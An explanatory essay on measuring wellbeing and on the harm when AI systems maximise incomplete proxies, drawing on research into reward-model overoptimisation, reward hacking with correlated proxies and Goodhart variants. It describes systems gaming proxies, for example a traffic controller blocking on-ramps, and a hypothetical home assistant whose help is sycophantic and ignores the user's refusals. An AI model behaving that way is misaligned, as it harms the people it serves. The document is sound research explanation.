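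It isn't obvious which machine is right. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for a nicer memory, yet the cold-water result suggests that most people who had tried both procedures would pick the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, but leave open which preference a doctor should follow. A better memory may also make a patient more willing to have the next examination, which matters because colorectal cancer kills about one in forty of the people who reach 50 without it, according to Redelmeier and colleagues. The longer procedure could therefore improve felt experience over a lifetime, even though it adds pain on the day.

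### Reading faces

Measuring wellbeing with a camera doesn't depend on people's memories or interrupt them, but it does rely on a link between facial expressions and feelings. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, tested that link against two standards. An expression is a reliable sign of an emotion if people usually make it when they feel that emotion, and a specific sign if they seldom make it otherwise.

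Facial expressions are not a reliable sign of emotion. The review draws on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional events. The intensity of the expression had an average correlation of 0.32 with a measure of the emotion, which is better than chance but far too weak for reading an individual. In two studies of judo matches, only 8 of 55 winners and 25 of 119 winners gave a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is supposed to be a sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did.

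Specificity matters even more to the home assistant, but most studies don't report it. Suppose the camera samples 100 moments when its user is happy and 100 when she isn't. If she smiles in 19 of the happy moments and, out of politeness, in 10 of the others, about a third of the smiles it detects don't indicate happiness, and it misses about four fifths of her happy moments. If she smiles equally often in both, a smile carries no information about whether she is happy.

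Newer work with machine learning is more encouraging in places. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Happiness was one of only three emotions, out of thirteen, that the actors portrayed with moderate reliability and specificity. But actors are trying to be understood, and Barrett and colleagues found that posed faces fit the stereotypes much better than spontaneous ones. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) used neural networks on 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces therefore probably contain more information than a short list of standard expressions can capture. This is compatible with the 2019 review, which never claimed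 that facial movements are meaningless. Still, a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos may be of little use for telling what a particular person feels at a particular moment.

Context would help in interpreting facial expressions. *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of a woman's face that is easy to misread until you see the whole photograph, which shows Serena Williams triumphant after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

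### Staying and coming back

Companies mostly measure what people do, because their software already records it. They often use hours spent on a platform as a proxy for satisfaction, but van der Maden and colleagues object that this leaves out harm to users. They also say that research on how behaviour relates to self-reported wellbeing is limited and inconclusive. Someone may spend three hours on a platform because she is absorbed, because she is lonely, or because she wants to continue without much liking it.

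The colonoscopy trial shows that a decision to return can depend on much besides the experience itself. Among patients who had the ordinary procedure, 67% of those with a previous colonoscopy came back, compared with 32% of those without one. An abnormal finding also made returning more likely, presumably because it gave the patient a reason to. The pain that patients reported during the examination did not significantly predict whether they came back, but their memory of it did. Of those who ranked it the worst of the eight experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. A system that learned from return visits would therefore get some information about patients' memories, mixed with a lot about their bowel health.

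### Can happiness scores rank two groups?

Self-reports are hard to interpret even when people answer honestly, because each person has a private rule for turning a feeling into a score. The scores are ordinal if we know only that a higher score means a better feeling, and cardinal if the steps between scores are also equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is the same improvement as going from 7 to 8. Averaging the scores makes sense only if they are at least roughly cardinal.

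Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that without this assumption we usually can't say which of two groups is happier on average. Take two groups of 100 people who choose between three answers:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if the answers count 1, 2, 3 | Average if they count 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 65 | 25 | 2.15 | 2.65 |
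| Group B | 25 | 40 | 35 | 2.10 | 2.80 |

Group A is happier on the usual scoring, but group B is happier if the step from "pretty" to "very" is three times as large as the step below it. We can't tell from the answers which scoring is right.

A group can give better answers throughout and still be less happy on average. Suppose two sisters both answer "very happy", while one of two brothers answers "very happy" and the other "pretty happy". The sisters look happier, but if "very happy" starts at 10 on some true scale of feeling, the sisters could both be at 11 while the brothers are at 20 and 9. The brothers would then average 14.5, compared with the sisters' 11. This can happen because the answers don't record differences within each category, and the top category has no upper limit.

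Researchers usually compare the average happiness of two groups by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each. Bond and Lang argue that this settles the ranking only if both groups have exactly the same spread. Otherwise, stretching one end of the scale can reverse the ranking without changing the order of any two people. They reversed the standard result in nine well-known areas of happiness research, using transformations they consider plausible. They also tested whether different groups turn feelings into answers by the same rule, and consistently rejected that assumption.

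This argument seems logically sound, but how much it matters depends on how unequal the steps are. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should ask how close scores come to being cardinal, because asking only whether they are ordinal or cardinal is too narrow. In the table above, the ranking flips once the upper step is more than one and a half times the lower one. If group A's lead were larger, the steps would have to be more unequal to flip the ranking.

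Kaiser and Oswald (2022) accept, in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, that a happiness score of 8 out of 10 is a made-up number on a scale that doesn't exist. But they followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several decades, with about 700,000 observations, and found that those with low scores were more likely to go on to leave their neighbourhood, partner or job, and to end up in hospital. A single score predicted these outcomes better than a combined set of social and economic facts about the person, and the relationship between scores and outcomes was close to a straight line. Kaiser told Oxford Sparks, in *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, that it is unknown whether this holds in poorer countries.

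The most useful part of the reply is the straight-line relationship between scores and leaving. If dropping from 8 to 7 raises the chance of leaving by about as much as dropping from 4 to 3, the steps on the scale are probably not very uneven. They still could be, if the link between feeling and leaving is curved in a way that cancels out the unevenness. Predicting who leaves also doesn't show that two people who answer 7 mean the same thing by it. Comparing one user's score with her own from last month avoids that problem, provided she hasn't changed how she uses the scale.

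### A scale that runs out at the top

A badly spaced scale can affect a study's findings, as a disagreement about income and happiness shows. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked people whether they had experienced certain feelings "during a lot of the day yesterday". They counted each yes as 1 and each no as 0. Happiness rose with income until about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. Killingsworth's phone study later found that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, in proportion to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same gain.

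Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the problem together in an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They concluded that the Gallup questions had a ceiling. At high incomes the average score for positive feelings was 89% of the maximum, so most people had little or no room to score higher. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a memory test that nearly all healthy old people pass, which can show how severe someone's dementia is but can't distinguish a good memory from an excellent one. Kahneman and Deaton had treated the Gallup questions as a measure of happiness when they in effect measured unhappiness.

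The team reanalysed the phone data and found the flattening only among the least happy 15 to 20% at each income. For the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. All these effects are small. The median person with a household income of $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person with $15,000.

The new account of the unhappy minority is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold at $100,000 and found no strong evidence of flattening there. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that the method compares different people at different incomes. It doesn't follow the same unhappy people as they get richer, so it can't show that more money wouldn't help them.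 Neither criticism affects the point about the ceiling, which depends only on how the Gallup answers bunch at the top.

Product ratings can have the same fault. If nearly every user already gives a thumbs-up, or answers yes when asked whether the evening was good, the system's score does not rise when it turns a good evening into a wonderful one. The score can rise only if the system fails less often, and the developers may conclude that their users are as happy as they can be.

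### Which errors more data can repair

Suppose that an instrument's reading of how someone feels is made up as follows:

reading = felt wellbeing + bias + noise

Noise is the part of the error that varies at random, such as when someone answers just after stubbing their toe. Averaging many reports reduces it. If single reports on a 100-point scale are typically off by 20 points, the average of 100 independent reports will typically be off by 2, and the average of 10,000 by 0.2. This is why Killingsworth could detect a five-point difference with such a crude question.

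Bias is an error that keeps the same direction. Patients give too little weight to duration when they remember an experience, however many of them we ask, and ten million more Gallup interviews would have given a more exact estimate of a plateau that the questions had helped to create. Correcting a bias takes a different kind of data, such as minute-by-minute ratings to compare with the memories, or ratings on a scale with more room at the top. A constant bias does little harm if we only want to know whether someone is getting better, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees high still shows a room warming up. A bias does more harm when the system's own actions can change it, as they do when the assistant saves the favourite song for bedtime.

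Some measures of wellbeing barely depend on how people feel. A judo winner's smile mostly depends on having an audience, and a patient's return to the clinic depends partly on what the doctor found. More data of this kind gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, so the only solution is to measure something else. Whether a measure has this problem depends on what we want to learn from it. A life-satisfaction score is a noisy but reasonable measure of how a person judges her life, but a poor measure of how she felt on a given day.

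## When raising an incomplete measure lowers wellbeing

Even if the home assistant's cheerfulness score always matched how cheerful its user felt, the assistant could still make her worse off if the score left out something else she needs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematical model of this problem (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020), a system that maximises an incomplete measure ends up taking as much as it can from everything the measure omits. The philosopher Sven Neth accepts that result in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) but argues that they chose the wrong condition for when maximising such a measure does harm.

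### How the model works

The model describes a state of the world, *s*, by a list of *n* numbers, its features. For an evening at home, these might be how cheerful the user feels, how much quiet she gets and how well she sleeps afterwards. The model has four other parts:

- True utility, *u*(*s*), is how good the state is by the standard people actually care about. It depends on all *n* features.
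- Proxy utility, *û*(*s*), is what the system maximises. It depends on only some of the features, and the rest are "unmentioned".
- The cost, *c*(*s*), limits what is possible. The system can reach a state only if *c*(*s*) ≤ 0, and raising any feature while the others stay put always raises the cost.
- Each feature has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.

The system starts in some state *s*₀ and can take any route through possible states towards one that maximises the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it settles in such a state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound.

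The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has maximised cheer but some quiet remains. Removing a little quiet frees resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't include quiet. The system can use those resources to add a little cheer. This raises the proxy, so it wasn't at its maximum.

This result depends on the features competing with each other. If rest made the user more cheerful, taking it away would lower the score, so the system would tend to preserve it. The model excludes such cases because it is built on the assumption that more of any feature always requires giving something up. It therefore suits things people have to trade off, such as the hours in an evening, better than goods that support each other.

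Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The best plan gives 5 to each attribute, for a total of 20. But the designers can't easily measure diversity or community wellbeing, so they leave both out of the proxy. If no attribute can go below zero, the plan that maximises the proxy gives about 7.07 to each measured attribute and nothing to the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the designers measure.

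### An evening of cheer and quiet

Neth uses a smaller example with two features, *x* and *y*. Neither can go below 0, and the system has to satisfy

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

True utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Neth suggests happiness and beauty as the two features. For the home assistant, we instead let *x* be measured cheer and *y* be unmeasured quiet. The units have no meaning outside the example.

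Each extra unit of cheer doubles its total cost, so going from 3 to 4 raises the cost from 8 to 16. The same is true of quiet. Spending the whole budget on one is therefore wasteful, and the best plan splits it evenly. With 10 spent on each, *x* and *y* both equal log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

A system that maximises cheer will cut quiet to 0. Quiet still uses 1 of the budget, since 2⁰ = 1, which leaves 19 for cheer. Cheer then reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25, which is also the true utility.

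Say the user starts at (3, 3), which costs 16 and has a true utility of 6. The assistant could first spend the unused part of the budget on cheer, and then start trading quiet for more of it:

| | Cheer | Quiet | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of quiet gone | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
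| Cheer at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The score rises at every step. The user benefits at first, while there is slack in the budget. After that, she gains cheer only by giving up quiet, and at a worsening rate. The first unit of quiet she gives up adds 0.42 of cheer, the next adds 0.17 and the last adds 0.08. She ends up 1.75 below where she started.

Now suppose she starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4. The assistant takes her to the same final state, (4.25, 0), and this time she gains 0.25. A company that compared her wellbeing before and after would correctly conclude that its product had helped. But if the assistant had raised cheer to 4 and left quiet at 2, her utility would have risen to 6.

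Neth calls these two comparisons ideal proxy loss and actual proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best possible state and the one the proxy leads to, which is 2.40 here wherever the user starts. Actual proxy loss is the gap between the starting state and the final one, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). Because the ideal proxy loss is 2.40, finding out what the user really needs and pursuing that is worthwhile if the effort takes away less than 2.40 in wellbeing.

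### When is the person worse off?

Losing every feature the proxy omits is not always harmful. Neth gives a case in which *x* + *y* can be at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. The plan with the highest true utility puts everything into *y*, so leaving *x* out of the proxy does no harm. The argument needs a further condition to exclude such cases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It concerns the set of states that have at least a given level of utility and satisfy the cost limit, ignoring the lower bounds. Compactness holds if this set is compact for every level of utility, which for sets of this kind means that it is bounded and includes its edges. Roughly, if you keep going in any direction, you eventually reach a state that either exceeds the cost limit or is worse than the given level. When Compactness holds, maximising an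 incomplete proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided that the unmentioned features can fall far enough.

That proviso is why Neth considers the condition too weak. The example of cheer and quiet satisfies Compactness, yet the user who starts at (2, 2) gains, because quiet can't fall below 0. If it could fall to −1, the assistant would take her to about (4.29, −1), where true utility is 3.29, and she would lose. Compactness alone doesn't determine whether she gains or loses.

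The condition is also too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a floor. Suppose we squeeze *x* + *y* into the range between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function σ from the reward-model formula. The ranking of states stays the same, so a user who starts at (3, 3) still ends up worse off. But Compactness now fails. For any level below the floor, the set of affordable states at least that good contains every affordable state, so it has no limits in the downward directions. There may well be a limit to how bad an evening can get, and it would be strange if that limit made proxies harmless.

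Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Since a proxy maximiser drives every unmentioned feature to its lower bound, it can't reach any of these states. The example satisfies this condition wherever the user starts, because the best evening includes 3.32 units of quiet.

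Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its lower bound and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. A proxy maximiser must then leave the person worse off than she was. The best possible evening without any quiet has a true utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if she starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but fails if she starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

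Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states from better to worse, so it avoids doubts about whether the steps on a happiness scale are equal. A critic could object that it comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the harm follows immediately once we know that the system will remove all the quiet and assume that any evening without quiet is worse than the present. But it gives designers a useful question to ask about anything their measure omits: could any amount of what we measure make up for losing this completely? Most people would probably answer no for sleep or friendship, and yes for variety in a playlist.

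Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. That seems reasonable for people whose lives are going fairly well, but less convincing for people who start with little of anything, since they have less to lose and may gain even from a crude proxy.

### Counting everything at the wrong rates

The obvious remedy is to add quiet to the score, but the designers must then decide how much weight to give it. Suppose they give cheer twice the weight of quiet, so that the proxy is 2*x* + *y*. The assistant then aims for about (3.74, 2.74), where true utility is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. It would remove all the quiet again only if cheer counted at least nineteen times as much as quiet.

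In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every feature people care about but trade the features off at the wrong rates. If there is a state that is bad by people's own standard, but where no feature can be increased without reducing another, then optimising some proxy of this kind leads to it. In their example, a system running a restaurant optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but could still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

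Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that such proxies exist, and that it is an open question how likely training is to produce one. In the example of cheer and quiet, the weights have to be very wrong before the result is as bad as leaving quiet out. But this depends on the shape of the trade-off. If each unit of cheer always displaced exactly one unit of quiet, giving cheer even slightly more weight than quiet would leave the user with no quiet.

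### Four other ways for a measure to fail

People often discuss these problems as Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples here apply them to wellbeing.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
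|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | An app promotes last week's top-rated playlist, whose listeners happened to have a good week |
| Extremal | The score reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | People who chat for half an hour a day feel better, so the app aims for six hours |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal | The assistant asks its user to smile, and she does |
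| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims exploits the measure | Staff whose bonus depends on mood scores survey only cheerful customers |

Quiet can be lost without any of these faults, even when the instrument measures cheer without error, the cheer is real, and nobody cheats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reasonably note that omitted features resemble the extremal type, since the worst damage comes when the score is pushed to its limit. But the remedies differ, because data on people who chat for six hours would correct the mistake about chatting, while no amount of data on cheer will show how much quiet someone is getting.

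Noise alone is often fairly harmless. Suppose a score is the true value plus independent random error, and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that the true value we should then expect is

average + (score − average) × (true variance) / (true variance + error variance)

when the error averages zero. If the two variances are equal, an evening that scores 10 points above average is really about 5 points above it. Evenings with higher scores will disappoint us, but they are still better on average than evenings with lower ones.

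This reassurance depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. If enormous errors are common enough compared with extreme true values, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the highest scores. If an app's sensor sometimes awarded a thousand points by mistake, most of the scores at the top of its rankings would be mistakes.

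### The curve in language models

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far developers can optimise a language model for reward before its answers get worse. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels and then optimised against the proxies.

One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far either method had moved the model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score closely followed these formulas:

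best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The gold score rises at small distances, where the α term dominates, then falls as the β term grows, even though the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, did better. Bell-curve noise can't produce such a fall, so Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to the extremal type. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

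*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy can also lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. A reward model that rates every answer 3 points too high is inaccurate, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no damage.

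The newest results connect the curve to the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. It follows that *K* should grow with log *M*. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well. For the smallest proxy model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

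Either way, the returns on feedback diminish quickly. Taken literally, the square-root formula implies that doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. These experiments probably understate the problem for wellbeing, because the gold model represents what a labeller would prefer and, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the set-up leaves out any further gap between people's labels and what they really want.

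### Correlation is not enough

Designers usually choose a proxy because, in ordinary circumstances, it rises and falls with what they care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward while the system follows some ordinary "base" policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This is close to the standard in Actual Balance, which also compares the outcome with leaving things as they were.

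In each of five simulated settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward until a system optimised it. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of the cars. The system learned to block the on-ramps of a motorway, so the cars already on it drove faster while the others waited indefinitely.

Another simulation concerned patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflected their health, while the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. On the true reward, where higher is better, the base policy scored −72.6 and the policy that simply maximised the proxy scored −599.0. When the researchers penalised the system for straying from the base policy, it scored −47.6, better than the base policy and close to the −43.4 it reached when they trained it on the true reward.

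Penalising unusual *actions* did not improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses look normal one at a time but eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual *situations*, such as those glucose levels, did work. For chatbots the two penalties are currently equivalent, because standard training treats each reply as a complete episode. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ as developers train models on longer conversations. A companion app might then send a series of unremarkable messages that together lead someone to see much less of their friends.

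Staying close to ordinary behaviour also limits the benefits. In the language-model experiment, the best penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, while optimising without one lowered it to 9.16. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. This guards against relying on one bad proxy, but it still requires assuming how strong the correlation is.

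### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy leaves out. From (3, 3), the assistant could then raise cheer only to 3.58, but the user would have a total of 6.58, very close to the best possible. For this to work, the assistant has to keep the user's level of quiet constant, so something must detect when that level changes. In a real home, the same would have to be done for everything else she cares about.

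Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The person regularly checks the state of the world and then gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the system off. To choose what goes into the proxy, they define the sensitivity of a feature as

(change in true utility per unit of the feature) / (change in cost per unit of the feature)

which is roughly how much good the next bit of the budget would do if the system spent it on that feature. At (3, 3), cheer and quiet are equally sensitive. At (4, 2), quiet is four times as sensitive, because another unit of cheer is four times as expensive. At that point the designers should replace cheer with quiet in the proxy.

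If the proxy always contains the most sensitive features, each small step improves true utility, given some further assumptions. The system must not waste resources, for example by reducing quiet without increasing cheer, and it must change things slowly enough for people to react. If the designers pair the most sensitive feature with the least sensitive one and hold everything else constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

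Neth objects that this assumes the original difficulty is already solved. The designers must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may have to go into the proxy, and they must know how much each contributes to true utility. If they knew all that, they would hardly need a proxy. The convergence result also relies on Compactness.

The objection is strong against the guarantee but weaker against updating in general. After the funeral, the user could say that quiet now matters more to her than cheer, without putting a number on either. The assistant would then know that the proxy was out of date, though it would still need a way to detect quiet before pursuing it.

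Developers already do something similar when they collect fresh ratings and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains. More rounds won't help with anything the raters never judge, such as how the user sleeps.

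### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's preferred remedy, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best available proxy, stop as soon as true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. In the table above, the assistant would stop at 6.58. This requires much less of the designers than updating by sensitivity. They need to know only whether the user's life is getting better or worse, and don't have to measure quiet or know how much it is worth.

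It can be hard to tell whether an assistant is making someone worse off. Some effects are slow, and a person may enjoy months of an assistant's company before noticing that she has stopped calling her sister. The cause of a change can also be unclear. A woman who has just lost her father will probably feel worse for a while whatever the assistant does, so a rule that stops the assistant whenever she feels worse could stop one that was helping. As she recovers, the same rule could leave a harmful assistant running. Someone also has to be able to stop the system. Neth thinks this is not guaranteed for AI, though it is probably easier to arrange than a perfect proxy.

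Stopping early is more practical in training, where developers can check a model before anyone uses it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues' rule gives a rough guide to how far to optimise for a given amount of feedback. Both groups use a gold model's scores to locate the peak, and developers have no equivalent scores for how well a person's life is going.

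### How fast, and how far?

The proof that unmentioned features fall to their lower bounds describes only where the system finally settles, not how long that takes. Neth notes that any estimate of the time would need stronger assumptions about how the system moves. In practice, the system may never get there, because it may lack the power to take away all of someone's quiet or other events may interfere. The harm can also come early, since the model allows the assistant to destroy the quiet first and add the cheer later.

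The theorems also don't show that using a proxy gently is bad. Both of the users above were better off partway through than at the start. One proposal for staying in that middle range is the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of always taking the best one. The most cheerful tenth of possible evenings would include many that still had some quiet. Cross and colleagues consider such designs a promising way to limit over-optimisation.

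In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless people have given it an astronomical amount of information about what they want. But however little information they give, some proxy would improve on the present if the system's capabilities were limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". This result establishes only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, so a company that counts smiles would still have to find out whether smiles are such a proxy and where the limit lies.

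## Help that is attentive but unwelcome

The home assistant used up its user's quiet with jokes, songs and kind questions, all of which look like help.

Help is attentive but unwelcome when a system aims at the person's good as its model represents it, responds closely to what it observes about her, and gives help she doesn't want in that form or at that time. The help may or may not benefit her, because "unwelcome" refers only to her wishes.

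Neglect fails the second condition, because a neglectful assistant would have played the spring playlist at eight o'clock whether she was in tears or out of the house. An assistant can also mix attention and neglect, as when it closely tracks her meals and reminds her to eat but neglects her grief because it can't detect crying.

Deception gives someone a false belief, and none of the thirty-one attempts did that. However, if the assistant silently held back her relatives' calls so that she could rest, it would deceive her without lying, because she would believe that nobody had called.

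Sycophancy is unjustified agreement with, or endorsement of, what a user says, believes or has done. A sycophantic assistant tells people what they enjoy hearing, unlike an unwelcome helper, but training on the same score can produce both behaviours. If a user says she handled a funeral badly and the assistant tells her for the fifth time that she was wonderful, the reply is probably both sycophantic and unwelcome.

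Paternalism means overriding a person's wishes for her own good, and it is justified when the reasons are strong enough. If she has swallowed a dangerous number of sleeping pills and asks to be left alone, the assistant should call an ambulance. If she has eaten nothing since yesterday but declines soup, reasonable people will disagree about whether the assistant should order it anyway.

### A loop with no way out

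The assistant's evening runs like this:

1. The microphone picks up ten minutes of silence. The model's only explanation for a long silence is low mood.
2. Low mood triggers an attempt to cheer her up.
3. If she smiles politely, the camera records a success, and the software becomes more likely to try the same thing again.
4. If she says "not now", the model takes the refusal as a further sign of low mood, which returns it to step 2.
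5. If she ignores the attempt, the silence continues, which returns it to step 1.

Every response open to her leads to another joke. She can end the loop only by going to bed.

The software's inference may be valid given its assumptions. Suppose its model allows two states, content and low, and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. Suppose also that contented people say "not now" to one offer in ten, and people in a low mood to three in ten. Each refusal then counts as evidence that she needs cheering up. It triples the odds that she is low, so the probability rises to 75% after one refusal, 90% after two and 96% after three.

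The model lacks a third state, in which she wants to be left alone and refuses nine offers in ten. If that state had started with a probability of only 10%, with the rest split evenly between the other two, three refusals would have raised it to 85%.

Jack Williamson took this logic to its extreme in his 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". Robots called humanoids arrive in a town under orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the housework, then forbid anything that might cause injury. They treat unhappiness with drugs or brain surgery, taking complaints as symptoms and a smile as a sign of a cure, even if the person is smiling out of fear. In the last scene, the main character tells his humanoid that he feels wonderful because he is afraid of the operation.

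### Why it looks like good service

An assistant that makes thirty-one attempts to help in an evening fills its log, while one that stays tactfully silent leaves its log nearly empty. A manager comparing the two by their logs would choose the busy one. People also tend to soften a refusal with a smile or a "thanks, maybe later", which earns the assistant more points.

The people who mind most also tend to leave, and their ratings leave with them. Say 100 people use the assistant. Sixty enjoy the chatter and rate it 8 out of 10, while 40 can't stand it and rate it 3:

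(60 × 8 + 40 × 3) / 100 = 6.0

Then 25 of the 40 give up on the product:

(60 × 8 + 15 × 3) / 75 = 7.0

The average has risen by one point, but every remaining user gives the same rating as before, so the assistant has made nobody happier. To reach 7.0 without losing anyone, the company would have had to raise all 40 dissatisfied users' ratings from 3 to 5.5, which is much harder than annoying 25 of them until they leave.

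A company would normally notice losing a quarter of its users, but new users can hide the loss. If 25 new users with the same mix of tastes sign up, the company has 100 users again and an average rating of 6.75. The simplest correction is to keep counting the users who left at their last rating, which brings the original group's average back to 6.0. Hibbard wanted his machine to keep counting people after they died for a similar reason.

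The departures can also affect training. People who like the chatter gave 60% of the ratings before the departures and give 80% afterwards, so a reward model trained on the newer ratings would favour chatter even more.

### Support that people don't notice

Research on couples offers some evidence that help can hurt when the recipient is aware of it. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) had couples keep separate daily diaries while one partner prepared for the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. When examinees reported receiving emotional support, they tended to be more anxious and depressed the next day. After controlling for these reports, the study found that examinees tended to be less depressed when their partners reported giving support. Many acts of support appeared only in the giver's diary. The researchers concluded that the most effective support is invisible,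 meaning the recipient doesn't notice it.

In three laboratory experiments from 2007, undergraduates had to give an impromptu speech, and another student, who was secretly working for the researchers, offered some of them advice or reassurance. Students who received obvious help became more distressed than those who got none or got it indirectly, apparently because the help made them think they weren't up to the task.

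The original team then repeated the diary study with more than three times as many couples, and the pattern disappeared. In *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, Shrout, Bolger and colleagues (2009) analysed diaries from 312 examinees and 310 partners, with mood reports every morning and evening. Examinees who noticed emotional support felt more vigorous and less angry that evening. But partners' reports of giving emotional support now predicted worse moods. The morning after such a report, the examinee was about 0.12 points more depressed on a scale from 0 to 4, whether or not they had noticed any support. On days when partners reported giving practical support, examinees were slightly less depressed in the evening.

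Partners may simply offer more comfort when they can see a bad day coming. The researchers adjusted for earlier moods and the approach of the exam, but a diary study can't fully rule this out. The negative effects also varied between couples, from substantial to none.

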